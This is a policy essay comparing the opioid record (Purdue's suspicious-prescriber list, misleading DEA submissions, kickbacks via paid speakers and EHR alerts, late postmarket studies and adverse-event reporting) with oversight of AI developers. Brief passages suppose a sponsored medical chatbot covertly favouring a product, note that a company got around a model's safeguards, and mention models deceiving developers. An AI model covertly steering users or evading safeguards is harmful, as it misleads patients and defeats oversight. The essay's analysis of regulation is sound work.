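The reversal over Prescriber-2 began when a senior employee questioned making a referral based only on "information told to us from others". The worry was reasonable, because some patients with severe pain need high doses, and a careless accusation can ruin a good doctor and leave patients without treatment. But a report to the DEA only starts an inquiry. Purdue also had more than secondhand information in many of these cases, because it could see how many prescriptions a doctor wrote and at what strength.

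### What a new tablet revealed

In August 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush. The change unintentionally provided the kind of before-and-after evidence that the long-acting opioid program lacked. Patients who swallowed their tablets whole had little reason to stop taking them. If a doctor's OxyContin prescriptions fell sharply after the change, many of that doctor's patients had probably been crushing the tablets or selling them to people who did.

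Prescriptions from Region Zero doctors fell by two thirds soon after the change, according to the Information. The settlement describes a Purdue study covering August 2009 to July 2011 that found an 86 percent decline. The larger figure may reflect a longer period.

The study also found that Region Zero doctors accounted for only 38.4 percent of the total decline in sales. The rest came from doctors representatives could still visit. In April 2011 Purdue listed 134 prescribers with large drops, and it was still visiting about a third of them.

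A drop in prescribing was a good reason to look more closely at a doctor, though it did not prove diversion. Police, wholesalers and pharmacies were becoming stricter at the same time, and some honest patients may have disliked the new tablet. Purdue's staff did review some doctors because of such drops, so it is odd that the draft memorandum about Prescriber-1 treated one as reassuring.

Purdue responded to the lost sales by concentrating on the doctors who wrote the most prescriptions, according to the settlement. A consulting company told Purdue in 2013 that sales visits raised prescribing by 53 percent in the highest-volume group and by 33 percent in the middle group. Purdue's analysts had already found that the heaviest prescribers were the most likely to be involved in diversion, so the company was focusing its sales effort on the doctors who most needed investigating.

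The FDA's program for long-acting opioids ran during the same years, and its voluntary courses reached 88,316 prescribers in four years. According to the settlement, Purdue's representatives called on more than 100,000 doctors and nurse practitioners every year, and they could return to the same office month after month.

### What Purdue told the DEA

When the DEA decides whether to register a company, it considers whether the company has effective controls against diversion. Much of the agency's information comes from the company.

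On 12 April 2011 a senior lawyer and a senior compliance employee from Purdue met DEA staff and described the detection program, which they said was designed to prevent Purdue from marketing to prescribers involved in abuse or diversion. According to the Information, Purdue told the DEA in further conversations around October and December that the program was effective. That October, the company sent its representatives back to Prescriber-1.

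The description of the program's design could have been accurate, since Purdue did have a reporting rule, a review team and a no-visit list. A DEA official who asked to see the procedures would have found a respectable set of documents. To discover the problem, the official would have needed records of Purdue's decisions, showing how many reports came in, how many doctors Purdue kept visiting, how many it later took off the list and how many it reported.

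Purdue also misled the DEA through its sales figures. The DEA's yearly production quotas should cover legitimate medical need without leaving a surplus for illegal sale, and the agency estimates that need partly from manufacturers' prescription data. If doctors write 100 prescriptions and 5 of them go to people who resell the tablets, the legitimate need is 95. A company that reports all 100 as medical sales can lead the DEA to authorise enough production the next year to supply the resellers too.

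Purdue presented its totals as medical sales without disclosing that Region Zero doctors had written more than 1.4 million of the OxyContin prescriptions. Prosecutors valued these prescriptions, written between May 2007 and February 2018, at more than $1.17 billion and listed 22 misleading submissions.

How much this raised the quotas is uncertain. The sum comes to about $109 million a year, or about 4 percent of the $2.8 billion in OxyContin sales that Purdue forecast in June 2011. Some Region Zero patients also needed the drug, so even a perfectly informed DEA would not have subtracted the full amount. In the plea agreement, Purdue admitted the narrower point that it had failed to account for potential diversion when it reported its sales.

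The totals may have been arithmetically correct, but Purdue misrepresented what they were. Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed this. The DEA also needed the Region Zero list.

### The day after the first plea

In 2020, prosecutors charged a conspiracy that began on 11 May 2007, the day after they announced the first guilty plea. That date probably reflects the end of the period covered by the first settlement, rather than a new scheme starting that day. Purdue had kept visiting some of the doctors in the Information despite warnings dating back to 2002, 2003 and 2004.

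But Purdue did continue operating under supervision. As part of the 2007 resolution, it signed a five-year corporate integrity agreement with the HHS Office of Inspector General, which committed it to compliance measures in return for keeping its business with federal health programs. The Inspector General's office closed the agreement in January 2013. By then, Purdue had listed and reinstated Prescriber-1, held the 2011 discussions with the DEA, and decided to keep visiting a doctor after law enforcement raided the doctor's office.

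The 2007 case was about false claims to doctors, and the 2020 case was largely about diversion and information given to the DEA. An agreement written to address one kind of misconduct can easily fail to prevent another. For example, a company may train its representatives to describe a drug accurately and still send them to doctors they should not be visiting.

The later crimes also fell outside the FDA's safety programs. Purdue pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the DEA, to helping doctors supply drugs without valid prescriptions, and to two conspiracies to pay kickbacks. Supplying drugs without a valid prescription is a form of misbranding under the law the FDA enforces, but no court found that Purdue had violated a REMS. None of the eight measures in the long-acting opioid program concerned doctors whom manufacturers suspected, so Purdue could have given the FDA complete and honest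 training figures without mentioning Region Zero.

### Paid speakers and paid prompts

The kickback charges concerned two ways Purdue paid to influence prescribing. The first was a speaker program, in which it paid doctors to give talks to other doctors. Such talks can be a legitimate way to share experience, but Purdue admitted that it paid two of the speakers at least partly to get them to prescribe more.

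Purdue itself assessed one of the two, Prescriber-11, as "not a strong speaker or presenter", and audience members complained that they could not follow the talks. Purdue still gave the doctor about 85 paid engagements and at least $476,000 in fees and other payments. Medicare paid more than $7 million for the doctor's OxyContin prescriptions over the same period. An internal audit flagged the doctor's high doses in December 2010, but senior executives, one of whom mentioned having had dinner with the doctor the night before, stopped the review.

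Prescriber-12 threatened to reconsider using Purdue's products unless the company hired them as a speaker. It did so three months later.

In the second scheme, Purdue put its promotion inside software that doctors used. Practice Fusion supplied electronic health records to tens of thousands of health care providers, usually for free, and made some of its money by selling sponsored alerts to drug companies. The alerts appeared on screen during appointments and suggested what the doctor might do. Purdue paid about $960,000 for a set of alerts about pain, which started in July 2016.

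The first alert prompted the doctor to record a pain score. If a patient kept reporting pain, the second suggested a longer questionnaire and the third a treatment plan. The third alert's list of options included extended-release opioids alongside non-opioid treatments, even for patients who had never taken an opioid. New guidelines from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended other treatments over opioids for chronic pain, and staff at both companies had read them.

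The companies agreed in the contract that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of a Purdue product. The primary goal, according to a summary that circulated inside both companies, was to increase prescriptions for Purdue's medicines. Purdue had earlier passed over the idea of an alert to help doctors screen patients for the risk of addiction.

A doctor at Purdue, whom the Information does not name, raised concerns in the spring of 2016. The company responded by dropping measures of how many patients switched to extended-release opioids and how much sales of Purdue's products rose from the plan for analysing the results. It did not change the alerts. When the two companies later presented results at a public symposium, they reported that doctors were recording opioids in fewer treatment plans, but they included no analysis of what doctors prescribed.

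The alerts appeared more than 230 million times before Practice Fusion removed them in the spring of 2019. Doctors who received them prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who didn't, and prosecutors concluded from this that the alerts led to tens of thousands of extra prescriptions. The Information mentions a control group but does not explain how the companies chose it. If the doctors who saw the alerts had more patients in pain, the estimate could be too high.

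This scheme could be harder to spot in an AI model. A doctor looking at a menu can see all the options, but if a drug company paid for a medical chatbot to favour its product, the advice might come as an ordinary paragraph, worded differently for every patient. An inspector would have to compare many answers to notice the pattern, or see the contract and the developer's instructions to the model.

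### After a developer bans an account

AI developers do something similar to Region Zero. They look for people using their models dangerously, such as to plan an attack, and close their accounts. This ends the developer's business with that customer but does not stop the person from opening another account or switching to a rival's model. The developer may hold the only evidence of what the person was planning.

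Purdue kept earning money from doctors after it stopped visiting them, whereas an AI developer loses the subscription when it closes an account. For an ordinary user, that is only a few dollars a month. The conflict of interest would be stronger with a business customer that pays millions. The developer's account manager might ask for a second look, as Purdue's sales staff did for Prescriber-1.

The rules described earlier generally don't require a developer to tell anyone about a ban before harm occurs. A customer's threat against a school, for example, would not normally count as a critical safety incident in California or a serious incident in the EU. In most such cases, the developer decides under its own policy whether to tell the police about the account.

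A rule requiring developers to report every flagged account would also be bad. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence. An automatic filter catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users. It would flag about 10,000 harmless people, including novelists, worried parents and teenagers making jokes. Fewer than 1 percent of the flagged accounts would belong to someone dangerous. Police would waste most of the time they spent on these reports, and people in distress might stop confiding in a chatbot that could help them.

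If trained staff read the flagged conversations and narrowed them down to 200 accounts, including 70 of the dangerous ones, about a third of referrals would be correct. Police would still visit some innocent people. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious and specific the threats are, and a developer should not have to work that out during an emergency.

Purdue's records suggest that an outsider would need more than the total number of banned accounts to check such decisions, just as the length of the Region Zero list is not enough to judge Purdue's. More useful figures would include how many cases reviewers wanted to refer to the police, how often managers overruled them, and how many banned customers the developer let back in. A regulator could compare these figures between companies without reading private conversations, but it would need to examine a sample of cases to know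 whether the decisions were sound.

### The attorneys general and ChatGPT

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. According to the article, OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

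These are allegations, whereas Purdue's affiliate admitted the facts in its 2007 case. Serious harm to some users would not by itself show that OpenAI misled anyone, since a product with hundreds of millions of users will be involved in some tragedies even if its maker describes it fairly. But OpenAI's protections could be the best in the industry and still fall short of what its marketing led parents to expect.

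The most damaging evidence against Purdue came from comparing what it told doctors with what its staff knew at the time. Purdue had the extraction study while its representatives were claiming that the drug was hard to extract, and it had the list of 11 patients while it was handing out the article on withdrawal. The equivalent evidence about ChatGPT would be OpenAI's internal test results and incident reports from the weeks when OpenAI made a particular claim.

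The states could have a harder task than Purdue's prosecutors did, because no regulator approves a description of what ChatGPT can safely do. The FDA reviewed OxyContin's label before the drug went on sale, so prosecutors could compare what representatives said with the approved text and the studies behind it. The OxyContin case also shows the risk of relying on such approval, since Purdue's representatives based many of their false claims on a sentence that the FDA had allowed on the label.

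## Postmarket studies and adverse-event reports that come late or never

Purdue hid evidence it already had, but more often the evidence the FDA needs does not exist because nobody has finished the study or filed the report. Makers of almost every drug on the market are required to supply this evidence by carrying out the studies the FDA orders and passing on reports of harm. They regularly fall short on both duties for ordinary drugs, usually without fraud, so the opioid record is less exceptional than the criminal cases make it look.

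### How many required studies get finished

A postmarketing requirement is a study that the FDA orders a drugmaker to carry out after approval. The study has a schedule, and the drugmaker must report progress every year. A postmarketing commitment is a study that the drugmaker has agreed to in writing although no law requires it.

In 2017, Steven Woloshin and colleagues examined what had happened to 614 postmarket studies dating from 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, makers had completed 54 percent, 25 percent were delayed or still under way, and 20 percent had not started, according to RAPS. FDA officials objected that the researchers had combined requirements with commitments and ignored justifiable delays. The Rheumatologist reported that, by the agency's count, 88 percent of requirements were progressing on their original schedules in the 2015 fiscal year.

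Both figures can be right, because the FDA's yearly percentage covers all open requirements, including new ones. If the agency orders 100 studies today and none has to begin until next year, all 100 count as on schedule before any of them has enrolled a patient.

The latest figures have the same feature. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* counts 1,636 open requirements on 30 September 2024, 70 percent of them on schedule. More than half of those on schedule (616 of 1,147) had not begun. The label "on schedule" is easy to misread. *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) described the 70 percent as "submitted on time", but makers had submitted final reports for only 185 of the 1,147.

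The same document also tracks batches by year, and these are more informative. Of the 316 studies that the FDA ordered in fiscal 2018, six to seven years later:

- 35 percent had met the requirement
- 24 percent were delayed
- 20 percent had been dropped, because the FDA released the maker from the duty
- the other 21 percent were under way, not yet due to start, or waiting for the FDA to judge the final report

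Some of these delays are excusable. The FDA measures delay against the original schedule even when it has agreed that a maker needs more time, and it can be hard to recruit patients for a trial of a drug they can already get from a pharmacy. Studies in children also raise the overall share that is off schedule. About 41 percent of open requirements for pediatric studies were off schedule, compared with 25 percent of those for studies ordered to investigate a safety risk.

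*Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a more favourable result, which appeared in July 2026. Maximilian Siebert and colleagues analysed drugs approved from 2016 to 2023 and found 88 trials that the FDA had required, or makers had promised, at the time of approval. Makers had completed 86 percent of these trials by the end of 2023. They published results for most of the completed trials, but less often for safety trials (75 percent) than for efficacy trials (94 percent).

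But 88 trials in eight years is a small sample when the FDA has issued about 299 requirements a year since 2018.

 

The sample covers only clinical trials, but the FDA can also require laboratory studies or analyses of medical records. A completed trial does not always satisfy the agency. The 2018 batch is the better guide to how often the FDA gets what it orders.

The studies that the FDA stopped requiring are harder to judge. Woloshin's team found that the agency had sometimes dropped a requirement without giving a reason, according to The Rheumatologist. The FDA replied that advances in science can make a study unworkable or pointless, which is surely true of some of these studies.

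Missing progress reports are harder to excuse than delayed studies, because a company that has trouble recruiting patients can still easily report the problem. In fiscal 2024, makers owed the FDA yearly progress reports on 750 drug applications, and the agency received none for 101 of them.

### The opioid studies ordered in 2013

In September 2013, nearly 18 years after approving OxyContin, the FDA ordered the makers of long-acting (ER/LA) opioids to study the risks of long-term use. Its letter, *Labeling Supplement and PMR Required*, set out five requirements. The largest was to estimate how many long-term patients go on to misuse the drug, abuse it, become addicted, overdose or die. Three smaller studies would develop and check ways of measuring those outcomes. The fifth requirement was a clinical trial lasting at least a year to test whether the drugs cause hyperalgesia, an increased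 sensitivity to pain.

The makers formed a consortium to do the work. Planning took until 2016, partly because an expert panel had to settle the studies' design. The FDA then replaced the five requirements with eleven new ones, covering two main studies, eight supporting studies and the trial. McAninch (2025) explained in *Regulatory Background and the Evolving Opioid Landscape* that the agency did this so it could track each study individually. Some of the supporting studies produced measures that the main studies never used.

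| What the FDA ordered in 2013 | Final report first due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Studies to develop and check measures | November 2015 | Became eight supporting studies in 2016 |
| Trial of hyperalgesia | February 2017 | Still a proposed protocol in April 2023; still to come in July 2025 |
| Estimates of misuse, abuse, addiction, overdose and death | June 2018 | Became two studies in 2016; FDA advisers discussed the results in May 2025 |

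A replacement order also comes with a new schedule, so a study can arrive years after the FDA's original deadline and still count as on time.

From 2017 through 2021, the first main study recruited two groups of patients who were starting long-term opioid use, one of 978 and one of 1,244, and interviewed them over 12 months. According to the FDA (2025), about 22 percent began misusing their opioids, for example by taking more than prescribed to control their pain. About 9 percent began abusing them, which means taking the drugs for a psychological or physical effect other than treatment. Between 1 and 6 percent developed an addiction, depending on the group and the measure. A history of substance use disorder was the strongest and most consistent risk factor.

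The second study used insurance and death records for people who began long-term use between 2006 and 2016. About 1.5 to 4 percent had an opioid overdose within five years, and about 17 percent of first overdoses over the whole study were fatal. At these rates, roughly 150 to 400 of every 10,000 such patients would overdose within five years, and 25 to 70 would die from their first overdose.

Both sets of numbers could be too low. The interview study counted only patients who completed enough follow-up interviews, and people in crisis are less likely to keep those appointments. The records study lost track of about 80 percent of its patients, and the FDA acknowledged that the study's entry rules may have favoured people at lower risk.

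There was also a dispute over the definition of addiction. The National Center for Health Research, a think tank, told the FDA's advisers that 22.5 percent of the ER/LA patients had developed opioid use disorder under standard psychiatric criteria. It took the figure from the consortium's briefing document and accused the companies of working with researchers to modify the criteria and shrink the number. Part of the gap has an innocent explanation, because the standard criteria include mild cases, whereas the FDA's 1 to 6 percent covers only moderate and severe ones. Some of the signs, such as failing to cut down, can also appear in patients who still have pain. The FDA had reviewed the study plans in advance, and a separate study had tested the measures. But companies that sell opioids took part in choosing the measure, and that choice made a very large difference to the result.

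On 31 July 2025, the FDA ordered changes to the labels of opioid painkillers. Makers had to add the results of both studies and stress that higher doses carry more risk. They also had to remove the phrase "extended treatment period", because doctors might take it to mean that the drugs had been shown to be safe and effective for indefinite use. The Washington Examiner's *FDA requires overdose risk on opioid prescription labels* reports that the FDA's commissioner called the change "long-overdue", and that the agency noted in its announcement that it had first approved OxyContin without study data supporting long-term use.

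The required trial has still not been completed. In April 2023, six years after its results were originally due, the FDA's advisers were discussing a proposed protocol (FDA, 2023). One presentation covered a design in which every patient first takes the drug, and researchers then randomly switch some of those who do well on it to a placebo. This spares patients in severe pain from starting on a placebo, but it leaves out everyone who did badly at first, so the drug can look better than it would in ordinary practice.

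Without a trial, the FDA knows more about the harm from long-term opioids than about the benefit. The consumer group Public Citizen, which had asked for tighter labels in 2012, told the advisers that there was still no data showing that long-term use for non-cancer pain is reasonably safe and effective. The two finished studies could not have settled that question because neither compared its patients with similar patients on another treatment.

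### How a report of harm reaches the FDA

Studies answer questions that somebody has already thought to ask. For surprises, the FDA relies heavily on adverse-event reports, which work like this:

1. A patient comes to harm, and the patient or a doctor suspects a drug.
2. That person can tell the FDA directly, through a program called MedWatch, or tell the drug's maker. Neither patients nor doctors generally have to tell anyone.
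3. A maker that learns of a serious reaction not already on the label must send the FDA a report within 15 days. It sends most other reports in periodic batches.
4. The reports go into a public database, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System. Agency staff search it for drugs that turn up with a particular harm more often than expected.

Adverse-event reporting is weakest at the first step. If a 70-year-old has a heart attack, the doctor may never consider the patient's new arthritis pills as a cause, and a busy doctor who does may still not file a report.

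Researchers can measure underreporting by searching intensively for adverse reactions, for instance in the records of every patient on a ward, and then checking how many were reported. In a 2006 review, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir collected 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median underreporting rate was 94 percent. Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in some of the general-practice studies, but in hospital studies their median underreporting rate was still about 95 percent.

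Multiplying every count by 17 would be the wrong way to correct for underreporting, because reporting varies a great deal between drugs and rises when a drug is in the news. A jump in reports may therefore reflect a television story. The reports are also limited to the fields on the form, and the fentanyl program's form left out the patient's opioid tolerance.

Actively investigating suspected harms can work better than waiting for reports. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) cites a project called RADAR, in which academic researchers investigated individual cases of suspected harm. RADAR found reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners that trials and routine reporting had missed, and it identified reactions sooner than the FDA did alone.

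### Device reports that the public could not see

Makers of medical devices must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, normally within 30 days. From the late 1990s, the FDA let some of them file periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports. This saved its staff from reading thousands of near-identical forms, but the summaries did not go into the public database that doctors and researchers used.

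Kaiser Health News revealed in March 2019 that device makers had used the program to report at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database showed 84 injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the nonpublic one held nearly 10,000 more malfunction reports. A surgeon who checked the public record before choosing a stapler would have been badly misled, even though the companies had done what the FDA allowed. The agency ended the program that year and published the old reports.

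Late reporting has continued. In a 2025 BMJ study, Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined more than four million device reports from late 2019 through 2022. About 71 percent reached the FDA within 30 days, and about 9 percent took more than six months. Many of the remaining reports had missing or unusable dates, so nobody could tell whether the manufacturer had been late.

### Sentinel: asking the records directly

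After Vioxx, Congress told the FDA to build a system that would not have to wait for someone to send in a report. The resulting system, Sentinel, uses the records of insurers and health systems covering many millions of people. These organisations keep their own data in a common format. The FDA sends them a query, such as how many new users of a drug had a stroke within 90 days, and they run it and return the totals without involving the drug's maker.

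Sentinel can find harms too rare for a trial to detect. In 2013, its pilot version linked the rotavirus vaccine RotaTeq to intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, at a rate of about 1.5 extra cases for every 100,000 infants given a first dose. The main trial before approval included about 70,000 infants, half of whom received the vaccine. At that rate, the vaccine would have caused about half an extra case in the trial.

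It can also show that an alarm is exaggerated, though a quick answer may be incomplete. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. The pilot system found that bleeding was no more common among new users of dabigatran than among new users of warfarin, the older drug. Doctors had probably been quicker to report bleeding on an unfamiliar medicine. A later, more careful FDA study of Medicare patients found more stomach and gut bleeding with dabigatran than with warfarin, but fewer strokes and deaths.

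The system was poorly suited to opioids. When the FDA ordered the 2013 studies, it had to explain why its other tools were insufficient, and it concluded that neither adverse-event reports nor the new system could adequately assess the risks of long-term use. Insurance records show that a patient filled a prescription and later went to hospital with an overdose, but not whether the patient crushed the tablets or gave some away. The agency warned makers that it was unlikely to accept studies based on such databases alone, because they omit many of the risk factors.

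The fentanyl program required much simpler information, namely whether patients had filled an earlier opioid prescription. Insurance records could show this, though imperfectly, without the manufacturers' help.

### Adverse-event reporting for AI

Gailmard and colleagues propose a reporting system of this kind for AI because testing before release has limits, developers know far more than regulators about what goes wrong, and regulators have little money to close that gap. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon alone invested $4 billion in Anthropic. Collecting reports is cheaper than licensing or auditing every model, and it could show whether existing laws cover the harms that occur.

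They reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the rules of 11 systems, including those for drugs, aviation and cyberattacks. From these they draw a design with the following parts:

- Developers must report a short, clearly defined list of severe events, such as security breaches and safety-critical failures.
- Users and companies that build on the models can report anything else voluntarily.
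- A developer that reports promptly and honestly gets some protection from punishment, unless it was wilfully negligent.
- Regulators revise the list regularly as they learn more.
- Reports go to whichever agency knows the field, so a failure in an AI medical device would go through the FDA's existing system.
- Outside researchers can study anonymised data.

The list is deliberately narrow because an agency that asks for everything may get so many trivial reports that it overlooks the important ones. But a narrow definition can leave out an event that nobody foresaw, as California's did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The proposal addresses this with voluntary reports and regular revision, though revision helps only after somebody has noticed the gap.

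Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary reporting can leave many events unreported even when the law protects those who come forward. Their most encouraging example is aviation, where pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA and escape some penalties. This protection appeals to pilots who might otherwise lose their licences, but a developer that faces no likely penalty for staying silent has much less to gain from reporting.

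They also argue that a company has less discretion when it must report an actual event than when it periodically assesses its own risks. This holds for a car crash, which is why American regulators can require makers of self-driving systems to report one within a day. It is less true when the duty to report depends on a judgement, such as whether a model deceived its developer.

The most serious of the four limits given in the paper is that a count of reports means little without knowing how much people use the product. Suppose a regulator receives 50 reports about one model and 10 about another. If the first has 100 million users and the second has 2 million, the second has ten times as many reports per user. Drug regulators can look up prescription totals, but AI regulators do not routinely receive equivalent figures.

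Reporting also depends on people recognising an adverse event. A patient usually knows which pills he took. But if a model writes a subtle error into a company's software, the damage may appear a year later, and the engineer who finds the error may not know that a model wrote it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most organisations do not systematically list the ways their AI systems could be misused, which suggests that many would not know what to look for.

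The other two limits are about scope. A new reporting system has to fit with the existing ones for health care and cyberattacks, or companies will report the same event several times. And a short list of severe events could divert scarce resources from familiar dangers, such as bias, to speculative ones.

### What AI incident databases collect

For now, the public record of AI harm consists mainly of databases that no regulator runs. Anyone can read the AI Incident Database or submit reports to it, but Gailmard and colleagues list it as having no formal legal protection for people who report. Most of its entries are based on news coverage. Editors group the articles about each event and record who allegedly built the system, who used it and who was harmed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that finds incidents by scanning the news automatically.

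These collections are useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but they can't show how often, because they depend on journalists. A chatbot that gives one teenager lethal advice will make the news, while a hiring model that quietly marks down thousands of applicants may never be reported. An increase in entries from last year to this year could mean more harm, more use of AI or more reporters covering the subject.

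Official figures could eventually correct some of this, but the new laws have not yet required anyone to publish them, and California's first yearly summary is not due until 2027. A single confirmed report, such as OpenAI's about the German wiki, does not show how many others developers have filed or should have filed.

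## How far the comparison between drugs and AI models holds

Drugs and AI models are very different products, so the opioid record is a warning about AI only if four claims are true:

1. The opioid safety programs failed.
2. They failed partly because the drugmakers controlled the evidence.
3. Frontier developers have similar control over the evidence about their models, and similar reasons to misuse it.
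4. Stronger duties on developers would do more good than harm.

The evidence gets thinner further down the list.

### Whether the opioid programs failed

The long-acting opioid program may have worked, and its courses could have prevented some overdoses. Heyward and colleagues write that nobody could assess its effectiveness, which is different from finding that it had no effect. They also conclude that the manufacturers carried it out largely as planned. The documents do not support citing the program as proof that educating doctors is useless.

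The manufacturers also had to produce evidence of whether the opioid safety program worked, and that part of the program failed. This failure matters more for AI because the new AI laws consist largely of reporting duties.

The fentanyl program probably did some good. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019), a Medicare study of the program, found that prescriptions for the drugs fell by 26.7 percent when it began. Opioid prescribing in general hardly changed that month, so a broad shift in doctors' habits is unlikely to explain the drop. The FDA employed at least one of the study's authors. Prescriptions later rose again as Subsys, the spray made by Insys, became the most commonly prescribed of these drugs. The study cites press reports that Insys helped doctors and patients through the program's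 requirements, so the company may have undone part of the benefit.

The Medicare study also found a smaller share of patients without known opioid tolerance (about 30 percent before the program) than the manufacturers' data later did (42 or 51 percent). One probable reason is that the Medicare researchers used a looser test of tolerance. They counted a patient as tolerant if the average daily dose was high enough over any of several periods, from the previous 7 days to the previous 90. A patient who took a high dose two months ago and then stopped could pass that test despite having lost tolerance since, and so still be in danger.

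So it is unclear how badly the fentanyl program failed. Programs for other drugs had problems too. In 2013 the HHS Office of Inspector General found that fewer than 15 percent of the REMS programs it reviewed had met their goals, and that half of the manufacturers' assessments were incomplete. A later paper, *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs*, describes the evidence on the programs' effectiveness as mixed.

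### How much of the blame belongs to the drugmakers

Much of the evidence in the Inspector General's 2020 report on the opioid programs counts against blaming the manufacturers. They filed their assessments on time, apart from one extension that the FDA granted, while the FDA was often late with its reviews. FDA staff said the manufacturers had made a good-faith effort, and as of September 2019 the agency had not found a violation of either program.

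That record is less reassuring than it sounds. By September 2019, four months had passed since a jury convicted the Insys executives. If executives could bribe doctors to prescribe a drug without the FDA finding a violation of the drug's safety program, either the program's rules covered too little or nobody was checking compliance closely. The remark about good faith also came from the agency that supervised the manufacturers, and it had some incentive to think its supervision had gone well.

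| Finding | Closest category | What remains disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Purdue assured the DEA that its program for spotting suspicious doctors worked, while still promoting opioids to some of them | Breach | How far Purdue's conduct raised production quotas |
| Insys executives bribed doctors to prescribe Subsys | Breach of criminal law | How much of the rise in fentanyl prescribing the bribes explain |
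| Fentanyl makers relied on surveys of what doctors knew | Design failure, since the FDA had agreed to the surveys | Whether the makers suspected that better data would look worse |
| Fentanyl makers reported no improper prescribing while insurance data pointed to thousands of cases | Formal compliance | Whether they chose weak methods or just followed a weak plan |
| Nobody linked the long-acting opioid courses to what doctors later prescribed | Design failure | Why the makers had not done the studies that the FDA suggested in 2016 |
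| Makers of long-acting opioids reused methods that the FDA had called inadequate | Slow review by the FDA | Whether they would have changed the methods if they had had more time |

All the clear breaches took place outside the reporting that the FDA's programs required. There is no good evidence that manufacturers falsified their assessments, so the claim that the programs failed because manufacturers controlled the evidence holds only in a modest form. The FDA depended on companies that had little reason to look hard for problems, and it accepted measures that it could not use to answer its questions.

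Independence alone would not have fixed this. If a university, rather than the manufacturers' group, had run the fentanyl surveys, it would have asked a similar few hundred volunteers the same questions and probably reported that nearly nine in ten doctors knew the rule. The FDA needed a better question, and a manufacturer with nothing to gain from the answer was unlikely to suggest one.

Some of the academic critics, including three of Heyward's co-authors, had interests of their own. Joshua Sharfstein, Baltimore's unpaid witness, had held a senior FDA post but left before the agency approved either program. Peter Lurie had been an associate FDA commissioner whose work included opioids. Caleb Alexander's consultancy worked for both drug companies and plaintiffs in opioid lawsuits. These ties could bias the paper in different directions. They matter more for its opinions, such as its view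 that the FDA gave up on better studies too easily, than for the central facts.

### Where AI developers differ from drugmakers

AI developers, like drugmakers, produce most of the evidence about products they need to sell. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, lists intense competition as a reason developers might skimp on safety. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that AI developers have worse incentives than drugmakers, because a drugmaker cannot sell a drug without FDA approval, while rich technology firms can treat fines as a routine business expense.

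That argument works better before approval than after it. Drugmakers complete their main trials because they can't sell the drug otherwise. Once the drug is on sale, this pressure largely disappears, which helps explain why so many postmarket studies run late.

The US government has also found a way to stop an AI model that never needed approval. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the company shut them off for all customers to ensure it complied. Sexton writes in *Check Before Launch* (2026) that the order came after another company found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told officials. Weeks later the government lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision.

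No opioid maker in this record faced anything so abrupt. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) points out that the country has no clear answer about who should make such a decision or what evidence should trigger it. A developer that finds a hole in its own safeguards may therefore keep quiet, because if it reports the problem, it could lose its main product through a process it can't predict.

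Some differences should make AI easier to supervise than opioids. Drugmakers could not see whether patients crushed or sold their tablets, but a developer that runs its model on its own servers can record users' prompts and the model's responses, so it has a much weaker excuse for not measuring common kinds of misuse. It can also add a safeguard for all its users at once, while the FDA was trying to influence 320,000 separate prescribers. However, outsiders normally have no copy of the developer's records, whereas Medicare had its own records of fentanyl claims.

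Other differences make monitoring AI models harder. The oxycodone in OxyContin is the same molecule as in 1995, but developers release new models every few months and can change the ones already in use. If an AI regulator replied as slowly as the FDA did on fentanyl, its comments would often concern a model that the developer had already replaced.

A drug is also a physical thing that inspectors can collect. *Certified Safe* describes Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine containing a poison used as antifreeze, which an American company sold in 1937 without testing it for toxicity. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the remaining 234 gallons, but more than 100 people had died. If a developer publishes a model's weights and then discovers a danger, it can remove them from its website but can't retrieve the copies that others have downloaded. Monitoring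 such a model after release can help improve the next model but can do little about the one already released.

Opioid safety programs relied on the doctors and pharmacists between drug makers and most patients to catch mistakes, though some of these professionals caused harm themselves. Someone who uses a chatbot at home usually has no professional to check its answers. A hospital that builds a medical tool on the same model can check the tool's answers. This is one reason the AI Now Institute (2024) argued in an earlier summary that FDA methods suit particular applications better than the underlying models. The institute suggests borrowing from financial regulation for general-purpose models, because nobody can list every harm they might cause.

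The comparison is weakest for the most serious harms. Carpenter (2024) describes "Knightian uncertainty" about harms from AI, meaning that nobody can reliably estimate their probability. Opioid overdoses were common enough to count and compare from year to year, but there is no past rate for epidemics that someone creates with the help of AI. If the true chance of such an epidemic were 2 percent a year, there would still be about a 90 percent chance of none in five years. Five years without one would therefore be very weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

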